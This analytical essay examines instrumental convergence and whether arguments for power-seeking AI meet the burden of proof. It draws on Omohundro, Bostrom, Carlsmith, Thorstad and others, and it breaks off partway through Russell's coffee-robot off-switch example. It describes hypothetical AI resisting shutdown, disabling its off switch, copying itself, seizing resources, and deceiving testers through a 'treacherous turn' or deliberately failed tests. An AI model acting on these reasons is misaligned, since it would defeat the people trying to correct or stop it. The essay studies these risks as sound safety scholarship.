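# Who must prove what about power-seeking AI: instrumental convergence, loss of control and the burden of argument

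## The three scenarios and the argument behind them

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate aims would share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an early version in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. It has since become a main reason for worrying that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect that loss unless somebody prevents it, and they ask critics to show why it would not happen. Critics answer that nobody has shown that it should be expected. Who is right depends on the exact claims made at each step of the argument, which vary considerably between authors.

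Three scenarios recur in the literature. In one, a system gathers resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics. More computers would help, and they need energy, matter and space, so the machine takes the resources that people depend on.

In another scenario, a system resists shutdown. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, describes a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess without power, so it acts to prevent shutdown, which is a very bad outcome by its own measure. Omohundro expects it also to break into other machines, copy itself and steal.

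The last scenario concerns what an objective omits. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a future system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives tumours to every living person because mass trials are the fastest route to a cure. The patients' suffering is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the objective neither requires nor penalises. This system need not seek power. The scenarios overlap, though, because a machine that gave enough weight to human welfare would neither give people tumours nor seize power stations to finish a proof.

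### The basic terms

In this literature, an agent is a system that uses a model of the world to pursue objectives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a traveller who wants to be in New York, so buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) uses the field's stock example, an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine may come to want a great deal of iron ore, but only as raw material, and it would stop mining if mining no longer helped it make paperclips.

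Expected utility is a way of comparing actions whose results are uncertain. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a chess robot assigns one unit of utility to each game it wins and values nothing else. It can enter a small tournament and win ten games for certain, or a large one with an even chance of thirty wins or none. The expected utilities are 10 and 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so it enters the large one. If shutdown means no further wins, raising the chance of shutdown lowers a plan's expected utility, other things being equal.

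Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's goals or behaviour and what its developers intended. Carlsmith uses the word for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, while others apply it to the goals themselves. Under either definition, misalignment comes in degrees. In Thorstad's example, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless.

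Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system. If Omohundro's chess robot copied itself onto a thousand other machines, its owners could still unplug the original, but they would have lost control of the chess-playing program.

The orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He admits some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easily engineers could give a system a particular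 goal.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report an objection from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who accept the orthogonality thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to threaten humanity would need a richer kind, which includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such a system might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any self-examination that transformed them. These cases show that dangerous goals can survive alongside general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover how often they would do so in machines.

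### From Omohundro to Bostrom

Omohundro assumed very little about design. In his lecture, he calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by choosing the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He argues, roughly, that a system that can rewrite its own software has reason to improve it, because it will benefit from an improvement for the rest of its existence. It also has reason to be careful, because a change to its goals would make its whole future worse by its present standards, so it makes its goals explicit and protects them.

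It also has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. In the limiting case, the agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent protects itself, because it achieves nothing once destroyed, and it seeks space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

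*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, appeared in a conference volume in 2008. In it, Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He allows for odd cases, such as an agent that deliberately changes its own goals by adopting a taste for costly revenge to deter attackers.

Years later, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) summarized the argument about survival. If a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. Omohundro was surprised that very smart people kept disputing this, some of them red in the face at his lectures. The argument is hard to dispute as a claim about what a machine should do if it has only one goal. It leaves open what a machine with several goals would do, and whether the machines people build will have the kind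 of goals the argument requires.

Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", which to him suggested an inner urge. He observes that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, yet nobody says they have a drive to do so. He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

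The 2012 paper qualifies its argument. An agent that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any one copy. Agents that can't expand easily, or that face rivals of similar strength, may not find further resources worth the effort. The argument that an agent would seek unlimited resources is strongest for what Bostrom calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious opposition. His example is a machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi. It would cooperate with people only until it expected to compute more digits by destroying them.

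In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom built these theses into an argument about human extinction. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* reconstructs it from three premises: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, it could have almost any final goal, and it would probably converge on instrumental goals that conflict with human interests. Bostrom hedged every step. He wrote that the first superintelligence "may" be able to shape the future of life that began on Earth, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to keep acquiring resources. He concluded that humanity "could easily" die out.

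Bostrom asks in the chapter title whether the default outcome is doom. His answer, as quoted in Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, a rapid climb from modest machine intelligence to superintelligence. Betz's formal map of the book's argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), gives the central thesis with the same qualifier. This claim is much weaker than saying that catastrophe is "the default outcome". A series of steps that may or could easily hold is a reason to take catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't yet show that catastrophe is more likely than not.

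In a related complaint, Agar argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that a superintelligence set on human extinction would be very hard to stop, but not the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one. That seems right about the scenes in which a machine outwits its keepers. The case for expecting hostile conduct has to come from instrumental convergence, according to which an AI could have reason to act against people without wanting them extinct, because it could use the resources that keep them alive.

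Some later statements are less guarded. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI systems to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. It concludes that the likely endings are "reliably bad for humans". It allows for a superintelligence that cares deeply about people, but its prediction is about a race to build ones that do not.

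### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote out the argument as a series of premises that readers can check one by one. The premises cover the period up to 2070, and each is conditional on those before it. The labels below are Thorstad's.

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans using models of the world; and those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).
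2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. Carlsmith suggests total damage above $1 trillion as the mark of high impact.
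5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith attached a probability to each premise, so his argument ends in an estimate rather than a proof. He relies less than some earlier authors on a sudden leap in capability or on one system dominating the world, and he tries to avoid modelling agents as maximising a utility function. In his premise about alignment difficulty, a system fails the standard if it would seek power on even one of the inputs it meets in use.

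Instrumental convergence supports two steps of the argument: that alignment is difficult and that some systems will seek power. If power helps with most objectives, developers will struggle to find useful objectives that it does not help with, and some systems will act on the incentive to seek it. Carlsmith contrasts the result with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to contain but does not try to spread, whereas a capable agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it.

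### Three claims of rising strength

In his thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent would do from what would help it. Thorstad treats these as separate claims and adds a third, which he thinks Carlsmith's last premises require.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal realization | Having certain things, such as power or resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. |
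| Goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. |

The inference from goal realization to goal pursuit fails for ordinary people in ordinary cases. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The inference to catastrophic goal pursuit is even weaker. Most people pursue some money, but few commit robbery for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, which most would find unappealing even if they could have it.

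The bank example shows that the inference needs another premise, but not that the premise is false of machines. Thorstad holds back because he has scruples, while Bostrom's pi-calculating agent has none because it values only digits of pi. A defender of the argument therefore has to give grounds for expecting systems whose other values are absent or too weak to restrain them. Thorstad himself argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit, not that it is untrue.

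### What "default" can mean

Much of the dispute runs through the word "default", which these authors use in at least three ways.

It can refer to what is typical across possible goals, as in Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" and the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal.

It can also refer to the default expectation, meaning what will happen if nobody takes special measures. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" has this sense, and the EA Forum's short reference entry *Basic AI drive* combines it with "by default" in its definition. A claim of this kind needs a stated baseline because developers already choose training data and penalise some behaviour, and a forecast about systems built with those practices differs from one about systems built without them.

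Finally, a default can be a presumption, which is a rule about who has to argue next. The presumed position stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it.

Knowing what is true of most possible goals does not settle where the presumption lies, because training may not pick goals at random. Bales and colleagues use the example of a system that proves theorems to show how widely money helps, since even that system could hire research assistants or pay for computers. Suppose that such a system might have any of a thousand final goals. For 990 of them, more money is always useful. The other ten are to find the best proof within a fixed budget, with any extra spending counted as failure. If a company trains one such system and training amounts to a random draw from the thousand, the chance that unlimited money would serve the system's goal is 99 per cent. If training reliably produces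 one of the ten, the chance is close to zero.

The tally of goals is the same in both cases, so a critic need not rebut an argument that rests on the tally alone. Anyone who relies on it must also give a reason to think that training resembles the random draw, or at least that it tends to miss the ten. Even then, the conclusion would be about goal realization, not goal pursuit. The critic can't assume that training finds the ten either, since the tally doesn't show that. Bales and colleagues advise both camps to look at the goals that future systems are likely to have, which may not be typical of goals in general.

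## Who has to prove what

A presumption determines who has to bring evidence, not which position is more likely to be true. The Oxford scholar Richard Whately explained the difference in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) through the presumption of innocence. A court that presumes innocence makes the accuser bring evidence and acquits when the evidence falls short, without supposing that most defendants are innocent. Likewise, a person can hold that developers ought to show their systems are safe without thinking the systems are probably dangerous, or think the danger quite likely and still accept that those who predict it have to make the case.

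### Rules for assigning the burden

The oldest rule, found in Roman law, is that whoever asserts must prove. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher refined it in *Dialectics* (1977) by separating two burdens. The person who opens a dispute with a claim keeps the burden of establishing it until the end, while the burden of answering the latest evidence passes back and forth. Once Carlsmith has given reasons to expect AI to seek power, a critic can't just repeat that nobody has proved it. Thorstad answers those reasons, so defenders of the argument must now reply to him.

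Under this rule, the more a party asserts, the more it has to prove. "Catastrophe is the default outcome" and "advanced AI will stay under human control" are both strong claims. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. He can support this much weaker claim by finding a gap in each argument, but doing so wouldn't show that advanced AI is safe.

Another rule, which Whately defended, lets the established view stand until somebody gives a reason to change it. It is hard to say which view is established here. People have so far kept control of their machines, which favours the critics. Carlsmith describes a rival precedent that many writers on AI risk cite. They argue that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent, and so should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves.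 He calls the argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will steer much of the process that produces AI systems. Neither precedent is similar enough to the case of AI to settle by itself which view should stand.

Expert opinion doesn't supply an established view either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, two thirds of them academic researchers. The results show that 21 per cent knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. Among the academics, 70 per cent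 had no real familiarity with it.

Even so, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. Agreeing with this falls short of endorsing instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's thesis is about reasons for action and doesn't require a spontaneous drive. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to have read the literature. Respondents' views barely moved after they read a short passage about AI, which for some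 was a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and those interested in safety may have been keener to answer. The survey does show that many people in the field have neither accepted nor rejected the argument, because they don't know it.

Another rule is that risking the more harmful error requires the stronger justification. In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), the philosopher Douglas Walton examined when a lack of proof can justify a conclusion, and safety is one of the clearest cases. Somebody who picks up a rifle should treat it as loaded until they have checked. It may well be empty, but a needless check takes only a few seconds, while wrongly assuming it is empty could kill someone.

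These rules can give conflicting answers about the same decision. Suppose a company is about to release an agent that can spend money and rewrite its own code. The company has said nothing about safety, and an outside researcher objects that the agent might copy itself to places no one can reach. If whoever makes a claim must prove it, the researcher has to make the case. If the established view stands by default, the answer depends on whether this release counts as ordinary software, which companies release every day, or as something new. If whoever risks the more harmful error must justify the risk, the company has to show that the agent won't escape, provided that an escape would do more harm than a delay.

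Walton's solution was to ask what kind of discussion people are having. A rule that suits an inquiry into what is true need not suit a decision about what to do. Even if the researcher in the example can't establish that the agent would copy itself, the company may still have a duty to check before release. Much of the argument about AI mixes the two kinds of discussion. People treat a failure to prove the danger as a reason to do nothing, or treat the size of the possible loss as evidence that the loss is likely.

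### The case for presuming danger, and the case against

One argument for presuming danger is that an AI system could have any of a wide range of goals, few of which seem safe, so anyone who predicts that engineers will build a safe system should explain how. But the proportion of goals that are safe depends on how one weighs the possible goals and what one assumes most of them are like. It is tiny if most goals are unlimited in scope and systems would pursue them by any effective means, but critics dispute that assumption. Even if the range of possible goals means that safety would need an explanation, there may still be one.

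The other ground is that the loss could be permanent, as extinction would be, whereas a government can lift a needless restriction later. This is the rifle rule at a larger scale, and it is a better argument, but it assumes that the precaution does little harm or can be reversed, which is not always true. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider what kind of ban would protect humanity for thousands of years. One version would allow present systems and forbid more powerful ones, though they expect the line between them to be hard to draw. More radical versions would outlaw machine learning altogether, or even programming languages, and a society that gave up computing for good would also suffer a permanent loss.

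Thorstad holds that catastrophic goal pursuit is a strong claim and needs a "correspondingly strong argument". He argues that policy concern also needs an argument as strong as the concern is large. As examples of its scale, he cites the international summit that the British government convened in 2023, gifts of over $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. This standard is hard to fault for beliefs, but for policy it omits that more burdensome measures need stronger arguments, so a ban on further research needs far more support than a summit.

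Danaher's objection is about evidence. An obvious reply to Bostrom is that people could test a system many times in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that a hostile system that is clever enough would know that people were testing it and would behave well until they could no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. The system might also fail hard tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Bostrom allows that there may be a short interval before a system realises that it needs to deceive, but he adds that it could then quickly hide this realisation.

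Danaher compares this with a move in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not permit pointless suffering, and that much suffering looks pointless. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand too little to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. In both debates, people defend a belief by claiming that humans understand too little to trust the apparent evidence against it. Critics of sceptical theism object that this doubt extends to moral decisions, because if any suffering might serve some unknown good, a person who finds an injured child cannot know whether to help.

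Danaher thinks the doubt raised by the treacherous turn might spread in the same way, at least through dealings with AI. Writing in 2015, he pointed out that, for all anybody knew, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might have been hiding its true abilities. He thinks this may discredit the idea, since engineers have long relied on tests and it seems absurd to ignore them all. Alternatively, he says, if people really can't tell what a superintelligence would do, it calls for more caution than Bostrom himself recommends, including an end to existing AI research. Danaher himself objects that people in the debate give a scenario a great deal of weight merely because it is possible.

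How much a passed safety test should reassure people depends on how often dangerous systems would pass it too. Suppose people give a new system a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that safe systems always pass the test. If dangerous systems pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 5 per cent. If they pass 99 times in 100, because they hide the danger, a pass lowers it only to 9.9 per cent. The pass is then almost no evidence of safety, and the original 10 per cent still needs some other argument to support it. Somebody who appeals to the treacherous turn can therefore explain why a clean record doesn't reassure them, but they can't count that record as evidence that the system is dangerous.

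Suspicion of this kind of deception need not extend to every machine. Carlsmith describes it as a fairly specific behaviour, which requires that the system care about what happens after its release, gain enough by being released, and hide its deception from people who are looking for it. These conditions exclude Watson and the self-driving car without a special rule. They also give defenders a definite claim to argue for, that a particular kind of system would meet them.

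### Carlsmith's numbers

The burden of proof also shifts with how an author frames the question. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong, and the table gives the conditional probability he assigned to each of his six premises. The last column restates each probability as the chance that the path to catastrophe ends at that step, as he does in an appendix.

| Premise (by 2070) | Chance that it holds | Running product | Chance that the path ends here |
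|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 60% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | 35% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 5.1 per cent, which was Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new numbers for each premise. Someone who now treats the first premise as certain and keeps his other figures gets 7.9 per cent. Treating the premise about incentives as certain too gives 9.9 per cent.

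He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he used low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied with his mood between 1 and 10 per cent. He also has two doubts about the whole exercise. The scenario seems to him a very specific vision of the future, and such visions usually turn out wrong. The friends and colleagues he discusses it with are also mostly people who already worry about it.

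Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the total too low. An author who is reluctant to write 99 per cent will get a lower total just by adding steps: five premises at 80 per cent each give 33 per cent, and ten give 11 per cent. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. The remaining steps might look more likely than they do today if runaway systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if researchers built such systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith acknowledges all of these problems, treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that the premises leave out. But he argues that a shorter list can hide how many separate things must go wrong for catastrophe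 to happen. His three-premise version, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, also comes to about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had grown used to the longer list and deliberately kept his figures consistent.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how people might survive. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh writes that people debating AI usually assume humanity will survive and ask how catastrophe could happen, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what could prevent it.

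Cappelen and colleagues find four survival stories and give a difficulty for each:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, count against this.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Every country would have to agree while each had an interest in the benefits of going on.
- In alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Scarce resources, and people's plans to control the systems, make a conflict of goals likely.
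- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them. As systems grow more powerful, detection has to become more reliable, and there are limits to how reliable it can get.

The paper compares the survival stories to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where one intact layer is enough to prevent destruction. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails given that all the earlier ones have. If each of the four chances were 50 per cent, the probability of destruction would be 1 in 16, or 6.25 per cent. To get below 1 per cent with four equal layers, an optimist must believe that each has at least about a 68 per cent chance of holding even after the earlier ones have failed. The paper concludes that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the survival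 stories. Whether 68 per cent is unreasonable depends on the layer, but an optimist who accepts the calculation has to say which layers they are confident in.

They say openly that this reframing "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". It's hard to see why it should. The arithmetic is the same in both directions, as the last column of Carlsmith's table shows. Catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so humanity escapes if at least one fails. Turning the question round is useful because it brings out assumptions that optimists had left unstated, but it creates no new evidence.

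The two estimates also concern different events. Carlsmith asks about the years to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. The longer period makes survival much harder to defend, since a plateau or a ban would have to last throughout. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as failure to survive. They leave out futures in which AI systems hold political control but people still run their own lives, though Carlsmith might count some of these as disempowerment.

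Dung, a philosopher who has also written an argument of Carlsmith's type, praises the method but draws a different lesson about the burden of argument. He argues that neither side may treat its view as the default, and that each should be confident only once it has given strong arguments. He objects that the method misses ways to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman systems, most of them misaligned, but none able to take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no human being has destroyed humanity so far because individuals lack the power and large groups find it hard to coordinate. Adding a catch-all category for every other route to survival would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

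An author who estimates the risk by listing ways to die will underestimate it if the list is incomplete, while one who lists ways to survive will overestimate it. Dung therefore treats the first kind of estimate as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound, and recommends making both. If the lower bound is above the upper, at least one estimate must be wrong. The bounds hold only if the author has judged the listed scenarios correctly. Someone who puts the chance of a technical plateau far too high can produce an "upper bound" well below the true risk.

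In a later reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that they have given an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story for many competing systems, but they doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. One lists the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. Something else might come up, but the list is usually enough for a good estimate. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have long experience of friends missing parties and none of machines more capable than themselves.

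In the same reply, Cappelen and colleagues respond to Rory Svarc's objection that instrumental convergence doesn't show that AI systems would be likely to enter a destructive conflict with humanity. They say they never claimed it did. They treat it as one consideration among several, and it need only lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Thorstad's criticism is much less damaging to this modest claim than to the claim that we should expect catastrophe.

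### When a precaution is worth its cost

A decision needs a different standard from a belief. Let *p* be the probability of a loss, *L* its size and *C* the full cost of a precaution, including any benefits that it delays. If the precaution would remove the risk completely, its expected benefit is *pL*, and it is worth taking when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Take a loss of $1 trillion, Carlsmith's mark for high-impact power-seeking, and a precaution that costs $10 billion. The threshold is 1 per cent. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, and some create a new one, for example when a careful company slows down and a careless rival takes the lead. If the precaution removes a share *r* of the original risk and adds a probability *q* of the same loss, the condition becomes

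*p* > (*C*/*L* + *q*)/*r*.

With *r* at one fifth and no added risk, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. If the precaution also adds half a percentage point of risk, the threshold rises to 7.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 2021 figures give a 13.5 per cent chance of losses above $1 trillion by 2070, which is above the threshold in all three cases. Somebody who put the chance at half a per cent would reject the precaution in all three. Two people who put it at 10 and 90 per cent would both accept the precaution in all three, despite their very large disagreement about the future.

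The advocate of a precaution has to show that the probability of disaster is above the threshold and that the measure would work, but not that disaster is more likely than not. Critics often have a better case on the second point than on the first. Many of the people Field surveyed seem to separate the two questions. Of those who answered, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

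In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates objects to relying on averages at all. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, but he argues that means are misleading when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the true risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. The average is about 3.1 per cent, although the risk is probably tiny. For a single decision that people can't put off, the average is still the right figure to compare with the threshold, because it already accounts for how unlikely the bad case is. If people can learn more before they commit, the wide spread is a reason to do so, which makes Bates's point a stronger argument for research than against precaution.

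The formula has a well-known weakness. As *L* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so anybody who can describe a large enough loss can demand any precaution. If the loss were worth a billion billion dollars, one chance in a hundred million would justify a $10 billion measure. Bostrom made fun of this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it.

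One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The cut-off is arbitrary, though, and a person who ignores each of a million small risks may end up ignoring a large combined risk. Another response is to point out that a measure with one chance in a hundred million of preventing extinction may have about as large a chance of causing it by some roundabout path, and nobody knows which is greater. The argument for a precaution therefore needs evidence that the precaution is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. Danaher explains why Bostrom takes unlikely catastrophes seriously, and adds that an infinitesimal probability would not be enough but that 5 or 10 per cent might be. Carlsmith's estimates fall in that range, so he doesn't need the mugger's reasoning, unlike an author who defends a probability of one in a hundred million.

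Gradual danger also makes the precautionary principle hard to apply. Vredenburgh considers a version that tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. If AI makes the world more dangerous little by little, no single year of development reaches that likelihood, and the principle never applies. Cappelen and colleagues accept that politics works this way, but argue that in principle each year's decision should also count the later decisions it makes harder to avoid, since a society that depends on AI will find it difficult to give up. And if the danger keeps rising, it must cross any fixed limit at some point, even if nobody can say when. They also note that a ban in Europe alone would do little good if the United States and China carried on.

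### How institutions assign the burden

A law can assign the burden of proof before the philosophical dispute is settled. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may submit arguments that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects them, the company must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The possible risks listed in the Act's preamble include models that copy themselves and problems of control over systems that don't follow human intent.

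This presumption is deliberately crude. The amount of computation used in training doesn't directly indicate whether a system would seek power, but it is easy to measure. The presumption also puts the duty to argue on the party that holds the evidence, and the older rules leave out this reason for assigning a burden. A company that fails to rebut the presumption has to do more work, but it doesn't have to withdraw its model.

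The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it and sets a standard close to consensus, so a minority of serious doubters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. That may be right if a loss of control would be permanent and a long delay is bearable. But the statement doesn't estimate how much harm a delay would do, and without an estimate we can't judge whether the standard is too strict.

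A safety case is another way to put the burden of proof on developers. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have relied on safety cases for decades, and some AI developers now write them for their own models. A safety case replaces the question of whether AI is dangerous by default with a narrower one about one system in one setting, which people have a better chance of answering. If the developer offers no argument, that counts against it. In practice, the burden depends on who judges the case, and a company that judges its own can set a very low standard. Danaher's problem also applies here, because a safety case that rests on good behaviour in tests is only as strong as the reasons to think that the system couldn't recognise the tests and behave deceptively in them.

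Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between presuming danger and presuming safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that people don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They want governments to spend on resilience, including stronger defences where an attack would do damage, better incident reporting and more research to reduce the uncertainty. These measures also help against human misuse and ordinary accidents, so they are worth their cost even if no AI system ever seeks power. They think attempts to confine advanced AI to a few approved developers could do harm by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

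The recommended measures have a low net cost, so they pass the threshold at almost any value of *p*. This is a good argument for doing them first, but a weaker one for doing nothing else, because resilience depends on a society surviving that can absorb a failure, learn from it and recover. Someone who expects loss of control to arrive in small, visible steps can rely on such a society surviving, but someone who expects a capable system to hide its aims until resistance is useless would need a reason to believe that the early failures will be survivable.

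## Why a robot fetching coffee would resist being switched off

Stuart Russell uses a coffee-fetching robot, a counterpart to Omohundro's chess robot, to argue that a machine with no survival instinct could still have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. He states the argument as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice made up of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.

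### The coffee problem in numbers

A small version has four states. The robot starts in the kitchen with a working off switch. In the second state, it is still in the kitchen but the switch is disabled. The task ends in one of the other two states, either with the coffee delivered, which earns a reward of 1, or with the robot switched off, which earns nothing.

At the start, the robot can simply set off, in which case a person switches it off on the way with probability *p*. Or it can disable the switch first, at a cost *c* in the same units as the reward, and then deliver the coffee for certain. The expected rewards are

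leave the switch alone: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

disable the switch: 1 − *c*

The robot does better by disabling the switch when 1 − *c* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > *c*. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the results are as follows.

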